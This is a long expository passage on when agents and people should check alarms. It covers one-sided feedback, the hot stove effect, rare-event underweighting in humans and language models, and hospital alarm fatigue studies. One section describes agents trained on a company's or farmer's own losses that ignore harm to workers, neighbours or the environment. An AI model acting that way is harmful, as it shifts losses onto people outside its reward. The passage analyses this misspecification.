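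Gao and colleagues also explain that an agent learning a fixed quantity, such as the average reward for an action, needs fewer measurements as its estimate improves and can eventually stop. If the hidden state keeps changing, the agent may need to measure indefinitely. Leaks fall into this second case, because an aisle that was safe this morning may not be safe tonight.

Language-model agents do not reliably adjust to the penalty for a check, even when they know it. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small language model three boxes, one with a prize. It could accept a penalty to look inside a box or commit to one straight away. The model followed the optimal strategy in 23% of cases, but in 94% when the researchers also told it how likely each box was to hold the prize. In a programming task, the model always tested its assumptions before running its code, whatever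 the relative penalties for tests and runs. Reinforcement learning did not change this, but giving the model estimates of the relevant probabilities made its behaviour respond to the penalties.

Training has worked better elsewhere. In one example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an untrained model found the best of 14 options early but inspected all of them, paid 134 in fees and finished with −40.71. The trained model chose the same option but stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and finished with 66.29. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trained a separate program for each price to choose how thoroughly to verify answers to financial questions. As the price rose, the programs shifted gradually to cheaper verification instead of settling on one level. In some settings they were at least as accurate as always using the strongest verifier, possibly because that verifier sometimes changed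 correct answers.

### Losses that fall on other people

An agent can rank its alarms perfectly and still divide its checks badly if it leaves out losses to others. Suppose a leak does 10,000 units of harm, but the warehouse company bears only 100 and its workers and neighbours bear the rest. An agent trained on the company's losses will count the leak as a loss of 100 and use all 200 checks on temperature alarms. Using them on leaks instead would spare other people about 37,000 units of harm and add only about 27 to the company's losses. More training on the same losses would not correct this, because the agent is already doing what it is rewarded for.

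The reward in the wheat experiments had a similar gap. It covered the harvest, the price of fertiliser and the cost of measuring, but not pollution. Agents in every price scenario learned to apply the maximum amount of nitrogen allowed. Baja and colleagues note that where yields were low, the crop did not use much of that nitrogen, and the excess would harm the environment. Expensive measurements therefore led to a loss for others as well as for the farmer.

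Checks and precautions can also burden other people. HeartSteps users have to answer the surveys, and a bank's customers suffer when it blocks a legitimate payment. Zeimarani and colleagues count the harm to those customers separately from fraud losses, and assume it equals 50 reais plus 2% of the payment. An agent that ignored these burdens would check or block too often.

Even an agent that counts everyone's losses equally may leave some people unprotected. Killian and colleagues give the example of a diabetes programme with too few blood-sugar monitors. Giving them all to the patients who respond fastest produces the largest total improvement but leaves out others who would also benefit. In a simulated programme, their alternative made results three times more balanced between groups and kept 90% of the largest possible gain.

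## How experience of false alarms lowers an agent's trust

So far the warehouse agent has known that 1.9% of its leak alarms are true. Nobody can tell it that figure for a new detector, so it has to start with a guess and revise the guess after each check. Even an agent that revises correctly can come to ignore an alarm worth checking, and it may never discover that the alarm was worth checking.

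### Ninety-one false alarms in a row

Suppose the agent expects 10% of leak alarms to be true, and holds this view about as firmly as if it had already checked ten alarms and found one leak. Statisticians write this starting belief, or prior, as Beta(1, 9). The first number counts true alarms and the second counts false ones. Under Bayes' rule each check simply adds one to the matching count, and the agent's estimate is the share of true alarms so far:

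estimated precision = (1 + true alarms found) / (10 + alarms checked)

After ten false alarms, the agent estimates the alarm's precision at 1/20, or 5%. After 90, the estimate is 1/100, exactly the break-even precision of 1%. One more false alarm lowers it to 1/101, below break-even, so the agent stops checking.

Even when a detector with a true precision of 1.9% is working properly, there is about an 18% chance that an agent's first 91 alarms are all false and it stops checking. Other agents stop later. An agent that has found one true alarm stops if it reaches 191 checks without finding a second, an agent that has found two stops at 291 without a third, and so on. In total, about 27% of agents eventually stop. The rest keep checking indefinitely, and their estimates of the precision settle near 1.9%.

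The agents that stop checking do so because they look only one check ahead. Their arithmetic is correct, and they began by trusting the detector too much, not too little. After 91 false alarms, the agent still assigns a 37% chance to the detector's true precision being above 1%. It estimates that the next check would lose only about 0.01 units on average, but if further checks revealed how good the detector really is, the agent would gain 0.87 units on every later alarm. Krueger and colleagues found the same short-sightedness in agents that incur a penalty for measuring their reward.

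### No check, no correction

Once the agent stops checking, its estimate stays at 0.99%, because it learns whether an alarm was true only by checking it. This feedback is one-sided because an agent that overrates the detector keeps checking and can correct its estimate, but one that underrates it stops checking and no longer gets the evidence it needs to do so.

The standard model of this problem comes from *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000). In each round, a learner sees an item, accepts or rejects it, and discovers its true class only if it accepts. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes a packing plant where the learner decides from an apple's appearance whether to taste it. Tasting a good apple wastes it because it can no longer be sold, while a bad apple left untasted goes to market. For the warehouse agent, tasting corresponds to checking, and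 a bad apple corresponds to a leak. Grant and Leslie apply the same model to factory inspections and card fraud, where an investigation uses resources whether or not it finds anything.

In *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020), Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano proved that the expected loss of a greedy learner, which always follows its current best estimate, can grow in proportion to time. They consider a type of case that makes up a tenth of all cases, has nothing in common with the others, and has a true value slightly above the cutoff for acting. Random error in the first few observations can put the estimate below the cutoff, and the learner may then never observe that type again. One of their examples is a bank that sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so it may go on refusing a group of people who would have repaid.

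One-sided feedback is an idealisation, though, because an agent that ignores a true alarm may still learn of the leak if someone finds the puddle. Grant and Leslie say only that *immediate* information requires an investigation, and a cardholder may well report a fraud weeks later. In the warehouse, the first ignored leak would come after about 54 alarms on average. If the agent heard about it, that one true alarm would usually lift its estimate back above break-even, but only after the leak had done 100 units of harm. The agent might not hear about the leak if the vapour harmed the neighbours instead, or did its damage slowly. And if a leak does 10,000 units of harm, learning from the first one is a very harmful way to correct an estimate.

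### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and organisation theorists call the same trap the hot stove effect. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, retells the image of a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards avoids even cold ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, gave a theoretical explanation of the effect. People and firms repeat what has worked, so they drop options that at first look worse than they are and lose the chance to discover the error. Denrell and March argued that this could make a learner seem averse to risk or to new things when it merely had an unlucky start.

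A learner can come to underestimate payoffs even if it only samples less after poor early results, rather than stopping altogether. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) modeled a learner that draws two payoffs from a bell curve with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise it draws one more. It then averages everything it has seen. Over many learners, the mean of this final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero.

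Bad first impressions last longer than good ones of the same size because the learner takes fewer further draws after bad results. Suppose the first two draws average +1 and the learner takes ten more, which average zero. The overall average falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and the learner takes only one more draw, which is zero, the average rises only to −2/3. Denrell proved that this pessimistic bias appears for any distribution of payoffs as long as better early results lead to strictly larger later samples. A learner that took more draws after bad results would end up too optimistic.

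Bayesian learners allow for the size of their samples, and Denrell showed that their beliefs are right on average across all the situations they might face. Most of them still end up too pessimistic (53.4% in one simulation, and 57.7% when the payoffs were noisier). The average is right because the pessimists have small samples and so are only mildly pessimistic, while the optimists are fewer but hold stronger beliefs.

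If an agent checks less often but never stops, Denrell's bias fades as observations accumulate. A warehouse agent that reduced its leak checks to one alarm in ten would therefore correct a bad start, though slowly, while the agent that stops at 91 would not.

### People and rare events

These learners all remember everything they have seen and weigh it correctly. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) bears on whether people do the same. In the study, 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money. Each student faced three of six problems.

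The problem most like an alarm offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is like the effort of checking an alarm, and it is slightly better on average (−3 against −3.2). Among students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. Students who had pressed the buttons were also less likely to choose rare gains. Given a 2.5% chance of 32 points or a 25% chance of 3, only 12% of them chose the chance of 32, which was worth slightly more on average, compared with 64% of those who read the odds. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had predicted, although the difference in one problem was not statistically significant.

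People who learn the odds of a rare event from experience typically underweight it, meaning they act as if it were less likely than it is, whereas people who read the odds typically act as if it were more likely. An operator who has answered fifty alarms may therefore take the next one less seriously than an operator who has only read that 2% of alarms are true.

The students' small samples explain much of this result. They made a median of 15 draws per problem, split between the two buttons, and 78% of them met the rare event less often than its true odds predicted. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who met the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

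Small samples produce this pattern even when every observer counts correctly. Suppose many observers each check 50 leak alarms. They will find 0.93 true ones on average, but nobody can find 0.93 of a leak:

| True alarms among 50 | Share of observers | Precision they have seen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0% |
| One | 37% | 2% |
| Two or more | 24% | 4% or more |

The largest group has never seen a true alarm. The average over all observers is still correct because the last group has seen more than its share of true alarms, but that average does not help a warehouse with only one observer.

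Some psychologists objected that sampling error fully explained why people underweight rare events, and that people responded sensibly to unlucky samples. Barron and Ursino (2013) discuss this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* and argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The original experiment gives them some support. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in two and tried to predict the final choice from each half. The later half predicted 75% of choices and the earlier half 59%. People evidently gave more weight to recent draws, which seldom include a rare event.

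Longer experiments give better evidence. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had people choose between two options 100 times and showed them the outcomes of both after every choice. This kept participants out of the hot stove trap, and most would have seen the rare outcome about ten times. In one task, the first option always gave zero points, while the second lost 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise won 10. Someone deciding whether to check alarms faces the same kind of choice when a tenth of the alarms are true. People chose the second option only 28% of the time, even though it was better on average.

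The warehouse agent does much worse if it forgets older checks. If it judged the detector by only its latest 50 checks and stopped checking when none of them had found a leak, it would be certain to stop eventually, after about 84 checks on average. An agent that remembers every check has a 73% chance of never stopping.

### Language models that learn from outcomes

Horowitz and Plonsky gave the same tasks to two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models also underweighted rare events, in most versions more than people did. Depending on the model and on how it received its history, they chose the option with the occasional win of 10 between 14% and 49% of the time. Right after a rare event, the models became much more likely to make the choice it favoured, but this effect had almost gone by the next trial. In people, by contrast, the influence of a rare event dipped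 after about three trials and then slowly rose again. Listing the full history in each prompt did not remove the models' bias.

Newer models that reason before they answer seem to do better. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of gambles, presented either as odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 came close to maximizing average payoff, and their choices changed only moderately between the two formats, while those of conversational models changed a great deal. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles and gave the models the outcomes, so it did not test whether a model that weighs outcomes well might still stop gathering them too early, as the Bayesian agent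 did.

Models show signs of committing early in tasks where they gather their own evidence. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) describes how GPT agents playing a game of repeated choices among card decks tended to turn their first results into firm rules and then follow them. This description comes from reading the agents' output, not from counting how often the pattern occurred.

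Other agents have the opposite fault. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a source of information that kept failing. The agents recognised that its results were useless, but even after five such judgements they rarely stopped and answered without it. Agents like these would not fall into the warehouse trap, because their low opinion of a source hardly affects what they do, but they would keep running checks they considered pointless.

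### Which learners escape, and what they pay

A firmer starting belief is the simplest protection. The table shows four agents that update in the same way but start from different priors. The third column gives the number of checks each agent would waste on a broken detector whose alarms were always false, and the last column gives the agent's chance of eventually giving up on the real detector.

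| Expected precision at the start | Weight of the prior, in observations | Checks wasted on a broken detector | Chance of giving up on the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 10 | 10 | 87% |
| 10% | 10 | 91 | 27% |
| 1.9% | 100 | 91 | 27% |
| 10% | 100 | 901 | About 1 in 400,000 |

Surprisingly, the agent in the first row starts with the right estimate but is so unsure of it that ten false alarms in a row are enough to change its mind. Overestimating the detector protects an agent about as well as being sure of the right estimate, and an agent that is sure of an overestimate is almost fully protected. However, that agent would make 901 wasted checks if the detector were broken. Denrell and March describe the same tradeoff in organisations, where slower learning makes people less likely to reject a good option on little evidence but more likely to persist with a bad one. The source of a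 firm prior also matters. If the prior came from a maker's brochure for a worse detector, and was 0.5%, the agent would never make its first check.

Sharing data does not always make agents less likely to give up on an alarm. Suppose ten warehouses with identical detectors keep a shared record and start from the same Beta(1, 9) prior. The record can still begin with 91 false alarms, so the chance of giving up is still 27%. With separate records, two or three of the ten agents would typically give up, whereas with a shared record either all of them do or none do.

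Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) proved a similar result in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* for agents that arrive one after another and see everything their predecessors saw. Each agent makes a few decisions, incurs a small penalty whenever it tries one of two uncertain options, and may skip a turn, so it has some reason to experiment for its own benefit. Even so, the agents always have a positive probability of abandoning the better option after a limited number of tries, and the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of agents. The theorem does not specify how large that probability is. For the warehouse detector, it may be anything from negligible to 87%, as the table shows.

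Sharing results works much better if the agents first commit to gathering a fixed amount of data. If each of the ten agents makes 91 checks whatever the results, and they pool the results only afterwards, the pooled estimate has about a 1% chance of falling below 1%. This commits them to 910 checks in total, which they would regret only if the detector really were not worth checking.

The most dependable remedy is never to stop exploring completely. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) describes a rule from the original work on apple tasting, under which the learner tastes an apple it would otherwise leave with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes and t the number of apples tasted so far. With no mistakes, this probability is 10% after 100 tastings and 1% after 10,000, so it shrinks but never reaches zero.

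Grant and Leslie studied Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 in which a learner explores more when it is more uncertain. At each alarm, the agent draws a precision at random from its current belief and acts as if it were true. After 91 false alarms, it would still check 37% of leak alarms, because it assigns a 37% probability to the precision being above 1%. After 500 in a row, it would check fewer than 1%. Jiang and colleagues reach a similar result without randomness by adding an uncertainty bonus to each estimate, so the learner checks whatever might plausibly be worth checking.

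Theorists measure how well a learner explores by its regret, the extra loss compared with an agent that knew the best rule from the start. For a learner stuck in the trap, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Grant and Leslie report that the best achievable regret in standard apple tasting grows with the square root of that number, and that Thompson sampling comes close to it. With 100 times as many alarms, a good learner therefore has about ten times the regret, so its average regret per alarm falls to about a tenth.

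Some rules are too complicated to learn from one-sided feedback, so the learner keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. Where learning is possible and some available rule is always right, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proved that a learner does not need to make random choices, although the paper's non-random method has a slightly weaker guarantee. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) found that some problems become much easier if the learner can choose the order in which it judges the items. For those problems, the number of mistakes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of items. An agent with a backlog of alarms might be able to choose the order, but not if it must answer each alarm as it sounds.

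Exploration is not always worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier study of spam filters in which a plain greedy learner did better than the apple-tasting method. This is probably because messages resemble one another, so a filter that rejects some of them still learns from the others. Banihashem and colleagues cite several similar results, in which greedy learners do well because the cases they meet are varied enough. An agent that can see the vapour readings has a similar advantage. It would keep checking the strongest readings and learn something about the weaker ones from each check. The trap is most dangerous with an alarm that gives only a siren and resembles no other alarm.

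All of this assumes that the detector stays the same. Suppose fewer than 1% of its alarms were true, so the agent was right to stop checking them, and an engineer then repaired it so that 20% were true. An agent that no longer checks cannot notice the repair. If it checked one alarm in 100 at random, it would need about 500 alarms on average to find its first true one, and by then it would have ignored about 99 other true alarms. If it checked one in ten, it would need about 50 alarms and ignore about nine true ones. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) divides the regret of such learners into regret from forced exploration, from the delay before they detect a change, and from ordinary learning afterwards. More forced checks shorten the delay, but they add regret even when nothing changes.

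## What studies of hospital staff and other operators found

Intensive-care nurses have a problem much like the warehouse agent's. Their patients' monitors sound many times a day, most of the alarms need no response, and nobody has time to go to every one. Researchers have counted these alarms, filmed nurses' responses and run experiments on students and drivers. People often respond less to alarms that are usually false, but not always. Nurses are also much better at picking out the important alarms than the term "alarm fatigue" implies.

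### How many alarms a hospital produces

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) gives the most complete count. It covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco in March 2013. In those 31 days, 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most only showed a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

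Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms. They examined the heart's electrical signal from seven angles (called leads), compared it with blood pressure and other measurements, and searched the medical records for signs of a cardiac arrest. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false, but the share varied a great deal by type:

| Alarm | Number judged | Share false |
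|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient accounted for 45% of the judged alarms. This patient's heart signal was weak in six of the seven leads, so the monitor missed heartbeats that were clear in the seventh. The overall figure of 88.8% therefore depends heavily on this patient, and data from another month might have given a different figure.

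Many of the true alarms did not require treatment either. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the rhythm, leaving 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. So about one in 320 of all ventricular tachycardia alarms required treatment, whereas one in 54 of the warehouse's leak alarms is true. Hospital researchers call an alarm nonactionable if it needs no response, whether it is false or true but unimportant.

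Some nonactionable alarms came from poor settings. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. This patient set off 211 alarms an hour over six days because the nurse neither raised the limit nor changed the repeated rhythm alarm to a silent message.

Drew and colleagues counted the alarms that a nurse might learn to ignore. They did not measure how nurses responded, so their count does not show how many alarms nurses actually ignore.

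### Whether more alarms slow the response

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covered research up to April 2015. Among the hospital units in its 24 observational studies, the share of alarms that needed action ranged from less than 1% to 36%. Nurses in one intensive-care unit responded to 93% of alarms, while on one children's ward, 70% of all alarms and 41% of the most urgent ones got no response within a minute.

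Only two of the studies directly tested whether nurses who had been hearing more alarms responded more slowly. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest, and 42.3 seconds for the patients in between. The roughly 12-second difference between the top and bottom quarters is small, and the overall result was only just statistically significant. Voepel-Lewis and colleagues also found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms, although the cry-wolf effect would predict one.

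The other study found a clearer pattern. Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician, and colleagues filmed 40 children at a hospital in Philadelphia, half on general wards and half in intensive care, for a total of 210 hours. According to ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, several cameras showed the child, the monitor and anyone who came to help, so reviewers could judge each alarm and time the response without following a nurse around. Of about 5,000 alarms, 99% of those on the wards and 87% of those in intensive care were nonactionable. The more nonactionable alarms a child had set off in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one, and this trend was statistically significant in both settings.

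The study is good evidence that responses slow down after many nonactionable alarms, but it does not explain why. The researchers observed ordinary care and did not control how many alarms each nurse heard. A child who has set off forty harmless alarms in two hours probably differs from one who has set off two, and the nurse may have good reason to expect the forty-first to be harmless too. The nurse may also be busier. Bonafide called the study a good first step and said firm conclusions would require more advanced studies that accounted for other variables.

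A larger Swedish dataset suggests that the delay mainly affects less severe alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed severe alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, after a median of 11 seconds, and less severe ones after 132 seconds. Both medians rose in busier hours, by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for severe alarms, and by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour for less severe ones.

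Technical alarms, which warn of problems such as a loose sensor, rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 an hour in the afternoon. If response time increases linearly with the number of technical alarms, the extra 250 an hour would add about two seconds to the response to a severe alarm and 52 seconds to the response to a less severe one.

Part of this difference may come from the equipment. Staff had to confirm severe alarms by hand at the bedside, while less severe ones stopped on their own if the patient recovered, which made confirming them less urgent. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell true alarms from false ones and did not measure how many alarms each nurse had heard.

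The researchers also interviewed 20 staff. Some thought that frequent alarms delayed responses to patients' abnormal vital signs, while others thought colleagues still reacted quickly to severe ones. The timings mostly support the second view. The interviews also suggested a cause of inaction unrelated to false alarms. Nobody had specific responsibility for the central monitors, and one physician said colleagues might not react because each thought the alarm was someone else's problem.

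### Which alarms nurses answer

Bonafide and colleagues published a larger video study in 2017. It covered 100 patients and 38 nurses on one inpatient unit in 551 hours of video, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, meaning the monitor had measured the child correctly, but only 50 were important enough to need action. Nurses responded to those 50 in about a minute on average, while the adjusted median response time for alarms in general was 10.4 minutes.

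Two nursing researchers in Texas called the long delays "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. Bonafide thought the nurses were doing a great job of predicting which alarms would be important. The results support this view, because nurses who chose alarms at random would have reached the 50 important ones no faster than the rest. They must have used other information, perhaps the type of alarm or what they knew about the child. However, 50 is a small number, and a child could have waited much longer than the one-minute average.

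Nurses could hardly have gone to every alarm. Each child set off about 21 alarms an hour, so a nurse with three such patients who spent one minute on each alarm would need 64 minutes to handle one hour's alarms.

Nurses took 6.3 minutes to respond when no family member was at the bedside and 11.7 minutes when one was, presumably because a parent could call for help. HealthDay also reports slower responses near the end of the workday and among nurses with "chronic alarm fatigue". But alarms are only one of many reasons a nurse is tired after working for many hours.

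Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, identified some of the rules of thumb nurses use. They placed cameras in the private rooms of ten premature infants in a Dutch hospital for a total of 2,369 hours. They counted a response when a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds of a critical alarm. When no nurse was already in the room, nurses responded to 26% of these alarms, after a median of 55 seconds.

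The odds of a response were 1.47 times as high for a slow-heartbeat alarm as for a low-oxygen alarm, but only 0.35 times as high for a ventilator alarm. The unit's nurses also rated slow-heartbeat alarms as the most reliable. Nurses were less likely to come for infants with chronic illnesses such as long-term lung disease, whose low-oxygen alarms seldom needed action, and more likely to come for infants with acute illnesses such as sepsis.

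Each additional 20 seconds that an alarm lasted raised the odds of a response by 15%. Waiting to see whether an alarm lasts is an easy way to check it. Half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within 10 seconds, before most nurses could have reached the room, so waiting avoids many unnecessary trips. But it delays help for an infant who does not recover on their own.

The nurses received all critical alarms on handheld devices, so they may have looked at many of the other 74% without going to the room. Joshi and colleagues did not establish how many of those infants needed help. They also chose infants who were likely to set off many alarms, so the response rate may not apply to other infants.

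*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports 61 patient-hours of observation with nine nurses, who explained some of their decisions. The nurses chose not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside a child's room, and did not assess the child further. Their most common reason was that the situation was reassuring, for example because a medical team was already in the room. A response-time study might count such a case as alarm fatigue, even though the nurse was not discounting the alarm because of earlier false ones. When the nurses did respond, they judged that the child needed an intervention only 7% of the time.

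### What questionnaires measure

Much of the research on alarm fatigue does not measure response times. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that questionnaires were the most common way to measure alarm fatigue. Only six studies observed behaviour or measured alarms directly, and two used laboratory experiments. The reviewers also found no agreed definition, and proposed one that combines sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness. These do not always occur together, since a nurse may find alarms exhausting and still respond to every important one, or calmly ignore most of them.

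Questionnaire results are hard to compare with response times. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70 nurses in Munich and found an average alarm fatigue score of 17.7 out of 36, which they considered moderate to high. Only one of the nine scored items was about how quickly staff responded. The others covered topics such as headaches, interruptions and whether the ward updated its alarm procedures.

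Nurses' alarm fatigue scores did not differ significantly by years of experience or days worked per month, although nurses who spend more time in intensive care might be expected to score higher if exposure to alarms causes fatigue. The survey could easily have missed a real difference, because only six of the nurses compared had a year's experience or less, and only nine worked eight days a month or fewer. The studies that Michels and colleagues reviewed disagreed, with some linking experience to more alarm fatigue and others to less.

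Some claims have become stronger as one review cited another. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot et al., 2020) reviewed seven interview and survey studies covering 389 nurses. It reported that 93% of the nurses in one study thought alarm fatigue *may* cause staff to silence or ignore alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund et al., 2026) cites that review but presents the nurses' opinion as something that had happened, stating that 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue *led to* silencing or ignoring alarms. The 2026 review included 13 studies regardless of quality, so it is better evidence of how nurses feel about alarms than of how often they miss a true one.

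Another recent survey, *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, did find that nurses with more alarm fatigue also reported more problems with staffing, equipment and communication that led them to miss care. But the correlations were weak, and understaffing might cause both the missed care and the fatigue.

### Experiments on false alarms

In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, a habit psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none.

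People who match their response rate to an alarm's reliability have noticed how reliable it is, but they use that knowledge poorly. If 75% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, someone who always responds is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Matching would do even more harm in the warehouse. An agent that checked 1.9% of its leak alarms would make about ten checks, usually find no leak, and lose about 992 units on average, compared with 559 if it checked every alarm. Its occasional checks would at least let it keep learning about the detector.

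Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 participants to study when people ignore alarms. Participants did a simulated quality-control job with an alarm system's help while also doing other work. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. In the first experiment, where participants could not verify alarms, most left a substantial number unanswered when half of the alarms or fewer were true.

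In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against the underlying data, and the cry-wolf effect became much smaller even though checking took time from another task. The effect stayed small in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. In the fourth experiment, which added another task, the benefit of being able to check alarms depended on workload. People who ignore an unreliable alarm may therefore be willing to investigate it if they have the means and enough time.

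Manzey and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments that found different patterns. Getty and colleagues reported a fairly sharp change instead of gradual matching. People mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and slowly when 25% were. Bliss later reviewed his own experiments and found that up to 52% of people used an all-or-none strategy when they could not verify alarms, but no more than 12% did so when they could. Probability matching is therefore common but depends on the situation.

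False alarms may also affect what people do when an alarm is silent. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means feeling free to do nothing when it is silent. One theory is that false alarms reduce compliance while missed hazards reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues cite experiments by Dixon and Wickens in 2006 that support this theory, but also later work by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which false alarms reduced both. If the later work is right, false alarms take up attention both when they sound and when the system is silent, because an operator who no longer trusts the system has to keep watching for hazards.

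Experiments with drivers have produced conflicting results too. In one experiment from *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether the warnings were fairly reliable or not. Some of the earlier simulator studies it cites found that drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found that false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

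### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts were nuisances at American centres that handle aircraft between airports. The estimate relied partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it cannot show whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered.

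In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks surrounding 497 alerts to judge whether each alert was true and whether an aircraft changed course. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, and that the share varied between facilities. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often. The study therefore found no sign that false alerts had taught controllers to distrust the system.

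One likely reason is that controllers did not depend on the alert. They watch the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert sounded. In this they were like the participants in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, who could look at the data behind an alarm. The alerts were also much more reliable than hospital alarms. About 53% were true, which is above the 39% at which Getty's participants still responded quickly and more than a hundred times the share of alarms that needed action in the 2017 hospital study. The controllers show that people can tolerate many false alarms when they have good information of their own, but an operator who hears only a siren might behave quite differently.

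### Tired, sceptical or overloaded

The three main explanations for why people respond less after many alarms are that their attention dulls, that they infer the alarms are unreliable, and that they have too much work.

*A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* emphasises dulled attention. It describes "conditioned inattention", in which staff who have heard thousands of harmless alarms assume without thinking that the next one is harmless. This partly overlaps with inference, because the assumption is usually correct. If dulled attention were the main cause, severe alarms should be affected about as much as minor ones, and responses should slow during a shift and recover after rest. Nurses in Philadelphia did slow down near the end of the workday, but they reached the alarms that mattered in about a minute, and extra alarms in Sweden barely delayed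 responses to severe ones.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* gives the usual account of inference, in which operators find that most alarms are false and lose trust in them. On this account, people should respond most to the kinds of alarm that are most often important, as the Dutch nurses did when they treated types of alarm and patient differently. In the laboratory experiments, too, the share of true alarms can affect responses even when tiredness is an unlikely explanation. However, probability matching shows that people may estimate an alarm's reliability well and still use the estimate poorly. Inference also doesn't explain why Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found slower responses to patients with many alarms but no link between response time and false alarms.

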